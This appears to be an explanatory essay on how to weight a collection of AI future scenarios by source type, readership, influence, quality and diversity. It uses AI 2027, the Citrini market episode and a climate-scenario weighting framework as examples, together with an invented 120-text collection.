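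Giving each group equal weight stops a prolific group from deciding the result. If each of the five source types in the invented collection gets a fifth of the total weight, a non-English text counts as much as four forum posts. The share of scenarios with slow progress and one actor in power rises from 7.5% to 10.8%, and the share with fast progress and rule by AI systems falls from 32.5% to 27.3%. However, three non-English texts now make up more than half of that 10.8%. The result also depends on how the compiler defines the groups. Splitting science fiction into novels and short stories would raise fiction's share of the total weight from a fifth to a third.

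Weighting by readership makes sense for studying what the public has heard. A ministry planning a public information campaign about AI should know which futures people already have in mind, and a few popular works probably supply most of them. Weighting by influence can give a different ranking, because a report with 200 readers may matter more than a bestseller if all 200 work in the same ministry. Weighting by quality makes sense because twenty careless posts shouldn't count for more than one scenario whose writers checked their figures.

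Readership and influence both measure attention, so weighting by them suits a collection meant to show which futures get attention. If the collection is meant to show which futures people have imagined, the same weights can make a future look well covered when only one popular text describes it, or make a future that ten obscure writers have described seem to be missing.

### What Google Books counts

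Researchers have made the opposite mistake with Google Books, Google's collection of scanned books. Many used its word frequencies to trace changes in culture, as if a name that appeared more often must have become more famous. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds pointed out in 2015 that the collection resembles a library with one copy of each book. A bestseller counts no more than a book nobody bought, so one prolific author can noticeably raise the frequency of a phrase without being widely read. They also found that scientific texts made up a growing part of the collection during the twentieth century, so a technical term could seem to spread through the culture when the collection had only gained more scientific books.

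Similarly, counting every entry in *60+ Possible Futures* would make one author's ideas look like those of dozens of people. The Google Books counts are a sound record of what publishers printed. A compiler who counts each scenario once can likewise report what people wrote, but would need other data to say what people read.

### Measuring readership

AI 2027 has better readership figures than most scenarios. A few weeks after its release, the AI Futures Project reported in a blog post about its reception, also titled *AI 2027*, that almost a million people had visited the web page and 166,000 had watched one interview with two of the team. Later accounts describe those visitors as over a million readers. But page counts don't distinguish visitors who finished the long scenario from those who left after ten seconds. They also exclude people who learned the story from a podcast or a news summary.

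View counts on social media are even harder to interpret. In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published an essay about an economic crisis caused by AI. *Will AI Doom Us All?* (McLean, 2026) reports that it had 10 million views on X, while the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reports 24.4 million, probably because they checked at different times. The firm had about 119,000 subscribers. A weight based on the larger view count would be about 200 times as high as one based on subscribers, and neither number shows how many people finished the 7,000-word essay.

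Sales figures are some evidence of interest in a book. But they leave out library loans and second-hand copies, and an old novel has had decades to accumulate sales. Forum votes come only from members, who vote partly on whether they agree, so a post that annoys people may have many readers but a low score.

Forum votes, page views and book sales have no common unit, so a compiler can't add them together or convert one into another. It is safer to rank texts within each source type, for example by marking the most-read tenth of forum posts and the most-read tenth of novels.

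Readership also partly reflects form. Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, said on AXRP that scenarios suit a wide audience because they feel more real than an abstract argument and are easier to finish. AI 2027's forecast would probably have had far fewer readers as a table. Weighting by readership therefore favours futures that make good stories, which particularly disadvantages scenarios of slow progress.

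Popular scenarios also prompt people to write similar ones. One reader of AI 2027 wrote "An Optimistic 2027 Timeline", in which a stock market crash, conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the events AI 2027 describes. The *AI Futures Project* page on the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki reproduces a grant announcement by the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote some of the AI 2027 team's drafts. He gave $30,000 to Bengüsu Özcan, whose team at the Centre for Future Generations writes similar scenarios in Europe, and said that AI 2027's reception in America had encouraged the grant. Weighting by readership therefore counts popularity twice, because popularity has already increased the number of such texts.

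### Measuring influence

Citations are the easiest sign of influence to count, but authors also cite texts to attack them. In its commentary, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites AI 2027 but dismisses one of the scenario's two endings as unrealistic. Weighting by citation count would still give both endings more weight.

Mentions by officials are more direct evidence of influence on decisions. In an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, recorded in Rome in May 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had read AI 2027 (Catholic News Agency, 2025). Readers of the interview disagree about whether and how the scenario influenced him. One critic concluded that it had failed to make Vance take a pause in AI development seriously, because he worried about falling behind China. Another thought it a great success that a vice president had mentioned a pause at all.

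Officials also mention works that nobody would use for planning. In June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi opened his remarks at *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, with a clip from *The Matrix*. If the compiler counted mentions in Congress, the film would outrank most think tank reports, even though Krishnamoorthi may only have wanted an image that everyone would recognise.

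An entry on an intergovernmental organisation's website can contain errors and may not express the organisation's views. The Citrini essay, for example, has an entry titled *Citrini Research Warns of AI-Driven Economic Disruption and Calls for AI Tax* (2026) in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. The summary, written by a language model, wrongly names Alap Shah as the head of Citrini Research. He co-wrote the essay with James van Geelen, who founded the firm. The page also carries a warning not to report its contents as the OECD's official views, so a compiler shouldn't record the entry as an endorsement.

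Executives' tastes in fiction are also evidence of influence. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent AIs called Minds run a rich and peaceful society, have received more attention from people who build AI than most policy reports get. Elon Musk's company SpaceX named ships after spacecraft in the novels, Mark Zuckerberg chose one of the novels for his reading group in 2015, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, discussed the same novel in a 2024 essay on how AI could improve the world.

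But it is hard to name a decision that the novels changed. Amodei used the novel to illustrate values he had already argued for, and naming a ship does not commit anyone to an AI policy. A compiler could ask for stronger evidence, such as a memo, budget or draft law that cites the text as a reason. Few texts would pass this test, and many such documents are confidential, so influence weights will usually depend on what people chose to say in public.

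The Culture novels are also hard to place in a collection of futures. An appendix to the first, *Consider Phlebas* (1987), dates its war to the fourteenth century, so even the broad inclusion rule would exclude the novel if applied literally. A compiler who weights by influence may have to decide whether one of the most influential visions of AI counts as a scenario.

### Did the Citrini essay move share prices?

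The Citrini essay, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", may be the clearest case of an AI scenario affecting decisions within hours. It is written as a memo from June 2028. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the plot. Companies replace office workers with AI agents and spend the savings on more AI, which leads to more layoffs. Unemployed professionals cut their spending and default on mortgages. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 38%.

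The essay came out on Sunday, 22 February 2026. On Monday the S&P 500 fell by about 1% and a large fund of software shares by more than 4%, according to NDTV Profit's *Citrini Founder Shocked His AI Prediction Spurred Stocks Selloff*. McLean puts the loss at about $700 billion, almost all of it in the first hour of trading. DePorre (2026), a market commentator, called the essay the main reason for the selling. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests more cautiously that this may have been the first market dip caused partly by a self-published work of fiction.

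Other news could also explain the fall. AP's *Financial Markets Wall Street* (2026) mentions President Trump's new tariffs before investors' worries about AI. IBM's shares fell 13.2% in a day, but Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026) links this to Anthropic's announcement that its coding tool could modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that many IBM machines run.

The best evidence that the essay had an effect is which shares fell most. Mastercard, DoorDash and the investment firm Blackstone have little in common, as McLean notes, except that the essay mentions them all. American Express, which it also names, lost 7.2%, according to Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026). A former Morgan Stanley analyst told Quartz that "every stock that got mentioned got mauled". Tariffs would be unlikely to hit these companies in particular.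 But the essay names companies that seemed vulnerable to AI, and investors had been selling shares in such companies for weeks, so some would probably have fallen more than the market on any day of bad news about AI.

Economists use an *event study* to separate such causes. They estimate how a share price would normally have moved given the rest of the market, then subtract that from its actual movement. For the essay, they would compare each company it names with similar companies it doesn't name, ideally using minute-by-minute prices. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) reports an event study centred on Tuesday, 24 February, with one trading day on either side, which includes Monday's fall. But the study concerns a different event, and daily prices can't separate the effect of the essay from that of the tariffs or Anthropic's announcement.

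The essay therefore probably moved the shares of companies it named, but nobody has shown how much of the $700 billion it caused. The shares that suffered on Monday recovered along with the market on Tuesday. Van Geelen said the essay gave already anxious investors something to focus on. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compares the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. He says the play made thousands of Americans panic, but some historians think newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic, which is another reason to be wary of early reports about a story's influence.

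An influential scenario can be a poor one. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal by Frank Flight, which Lichtenberg summarises. Flight noted that job postings for software engineers had risen by 11% in a year. He argued that replacing office workers on the scale the essay describes would need far more computing power, and that the cost of this power would rise until human workers were cheaper for some tasks. He also argued that the crisis requires the owners of AI to leave their profits unspent, when in practice they would spend or invest them. The dispute isn't settled, since wages can stagnate for decades while output grows, as in early industrial Britain. The essay would get one of the highest weights in the collection if the compiler weighted by influence, but one of the lowest if the compiler agreed with Flight and weighted by quality.

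The attention a text gets is also an imperfect measure of the attention its ideas get. Earlier the same month, Matt Shumer, an AI executive, published an essay warning office workers to be afraid for their jobs. It had 85 million views on X, according to Fortune (2026). Because Shumer's essay is mainly an argument, a compiler who admitted only scenarios would leave out the more viewed of the two warnings.

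### How climate researchers combine several weights

The most complete method for weighting a collection of scenarios comes from Beath, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*. They tested it on the IPCC's climate scenarios, in which a few computer models and studies dominate. They combine three scores:

weight = relevance × quality / diversity

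The relevance and quality scores range from 0 to 1. The diversity score is at least 1 and, despite its name, rises with the number of near-copies a scenario has in the collection. A scenario that is relevant, accurate and unlike any other gets a weight of 1.

**Relevance.** In the simplest version, a scenario scores 1 if it meets a condition and 0 if it doesn't. The condition might be that warming stays within a certain limit. There is also a gradual version, which gives full weight up to a threshold θ. Beyond the threshold, the score of a scenario with the value *m* is:

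relevance = e^(−(α(m − θ)/θ)^β)

The user chooses α and β, which set how quickly the score falls. If both are 1, a scenario 10% above the threshold scores e^(−0.1), or about 0.90.

**Quality.** Beath and colleagues compared each scenario with known facts, such as how much CO₂ the world emitted in 2019 and how much nuclear power it produced in 2020. They divided the distance from the true value by the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the scenarios. If the result is *d*, the score for that fact is:

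score = e^(−d²)

A perfect match scores 1, and a distance of one interquartile range scores 0.37. The paper is inconsistent about how to combine these scores. Its general formula multiplies them, so a scenario that fails one test completely gets a quality of 0, but its formula for the IPCC scenarios adds them. With eight tests, one complete failure would then lower a scenario's score by at most an eighth of the maximum. The sum can also exceed 1, contrary to the paper's definition, unless the user divides it by the number of tests.

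**Diversity.** The score starts at 1 and adds an amount for every other scenario, depending on how similar it is:

diversity = 1 + Σ e^(−S²/σ²)

*S* is the distance between the two scenarios, and σ, the *radius of similarity*, sets how close they must be to count as similar. If a scenario has one exact copy and nothing else near it, *S* is 0, the score is 2 and each copy gets half the usual weight. If the two scenarios are one radius apart, the score is 1.37 and the weight is 0.73. At two radii, the weight is 0.98.

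The full version calculates this for several variables, such as CO₂ emissions, economic output and carbon price, and takes a weighted average. Beath and colleagues started with 15 variables but kept eight for their main results, because many of the 15 were correlated.

They then applied the diversity weights to the same 97 scenarios for 1.5 °C that Sognnaes and Peters had examined. The median year of net-zero greenhouse gases moved from 2098 to 2088. For the 50 scenarios that reach net zero this century, it moved only from 2071 to 2068. The year of net-zero CO₂ moved by less than a year in both groups.

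The ten-year shift looks dramatic partly because small changes in weight can move the median a long way. The median is the 49th of the 97 dates, and only 50 scenarios have a date this century. The new date lies between the two that Sognnaes and Peters got by weighting studies equally and by weighting models equally, but the method can't show which date is right.

Weighting a collection to improve one kind of balance can worsen another. The new weights reduced the concentration of 1.5 °C scenarios in a few studies by 11%, and in a few models by 8–9%. But the supplement to *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* tests other variables and radii, and almost every version worsened the balance between types of climate policy. All versions still gave the earlier date for net-zero greenhouse gases.

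### Applying this to stories about AI

The relevance score carries over most easily. A compiler who uses the broad inclusion rule and records which further conditions each branch meets already has the information needed to assign it. In a study of forecasts, every forecast gets 1 and everything else gets 0. Beath and colleagues also let a scenario's weight vary by question, which works equally well for stories.

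Quality is harder to measure because a story has fewer facts to check. Coders can compare a scenario's claims about past years with what happened, and check whether its dates and numbers are consistent. They shouldn't score plausibility in the same way, because low scores would remove the neglected futures they are looking for. Accuracy about the future takes years to judge. Jan Kulveit has bet the AI Futures Project that AI 2027 will prove less accurate than "What 2026 looks like", the 2021 story by the same lead author. He will pay $800 if he loses but receive only $100 if he wins, so he is confident. The bet covers events up to April 2028, so a compiler working in 2026 can't use the result.

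The compiler can easily calculate the distance between two coded stories by counting the variables on which they differ and dividing by the number of variables. Where a story leaves a variable "unknown", the compiler can use the remaining variables and adjust the weights, as Beath and colleagues suggest for incomplete climate scenarios. Choosing the radius of similarity is harder. Climate researchers could base it on how much different models vary when they run the same scenario, but stories have no equivalent measure. If the radius is too small, hardly any texts count as similar, and if it is too large, they all do. In both cases the weights end up almost equal.

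Diversity weights also have a serious drawback for a compiler looking for gaps, because they can erase differences in how common each future is. Suppose the compiler treats invented texts in the same cell as identical and texts in different cells as completely different. Each of the 39 texts with fast progress and rule by AI systems then gets a weight of 1/39, and each of the four with slow progress and rule by AI systems gets 1/4. Every cell has a total weight of 1, so all six futures look equally common.

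It would be better to base similarity on features that don't define the cells, such as shared authors, advisers and wording. Two stories that reach the same ending independently would then each keep their full weight, while a story and a lightly reworded copy would share a single weight. Beath and colleagues note that near-identical scenarios from different models may not be redundant either. They also warn that diversity weights favour scenarios at the edge of realism, might encourage people to write such scenarios, and don't identify gaps.

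### What weights do to the 120 invented scenarios

Suppose that in a collection of 120 texts, one report has a million readers and each of the other texts has 5,000. The report describes a future with fast progress and rule by AI systems. Weighting by readership raises that future's share of the collection from 32.5% to 74.6%, and lowers the share for slow progress with one actor in power from 7.5% to 2.8%, even though the texts are the same.

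The loss of information shows in the effective sample size, which needs a different formula when weights are unequal. If the texts are independent and each value has a variance of σ², the variance of their weighted average is σ² × (sum of squared weights) / (sum of weights)². Setting this equal to σ²/*n*, the variance for *n* equally weighted texts, gives:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

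The readers add up to 1,595,000, so the result is:

1,595,000² / (1,000,000² + 119 × 5,000²) ≈ 2.5

For estimating how common a future is among writers, the 120 texts are now worth about as much as two or three. Dependence between authors would lower this further. (Beath and colleagues measure concentration by adding up squared shares. Applied to the shares of individual texts, their measure is exactly 1 divided by the effective sample size.)

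The next table compares several sets of weights. The influence row assumes that officials have cited only five reports, three that describe fast progress and rule by AI systems, and two that describe fast progress and many actors. Weighting by the square root of readership is a common kind of compromise that reduces the effect of very popular texts.

| Weights | Fast, one actor | Fast, many actors | Fast, AI systems | Slow, one actor | Slow, many actors | Slow, AI systems | Effective sample size |
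|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each text once | 18.3% | 23.3% | 32.5% | 7.5% | 15.0% | 3.3% | 120 |
| Equal per source type | 15.3% | 26.0% | 27.3% | 10.8% | 18.0% | 2.5% | 97 |
| Readership | 6.9% | 8.8% | 74.6% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 1.3% | 2.5 |
| Square root of readership | 16.5% | 21.0% | 39.2% | 6.8% | 13.5% | 3.0% | 56 |
| Cited by officials | 0% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5 |
| Diversity, by cell | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 69 |

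Weighting by influence reduces four cells to zero, although they contain 53 texts in total. Someone who saw only the influence-weighted row might commission a new scenario about slow progress with many actors in power, even though 18 already exist. The right response would be to send officials some of those 18.

Weighting by readership can also hide a gap. If the one science fiction story with slow progress and rule by AI systems had the million readers, the rarest future in the collection would have a weighted share of 64%.

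Giving one text so much weight also makes the results very sensitive to small coding decisions. Suppose the popular report, like AI 2027, has two endings, and the second leaves one actor in power. If the compiler splits its readers equally between the endings, the share for fast progress and rule by AI systems falls from 74.6% to 43.3%. Nobody knows how many people read both endings of AI 2027, or which one they remember.

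Compilers should publish weighted and unweighted counts in the same table, along with the weight of every text. Beath and colleagues warn that people could choose weights to suit the story they want to tell, so compilers should fix the weights before calculating any shares. They should also name any text that dominates the total, such as the report with 63% of the weight in the readership example.
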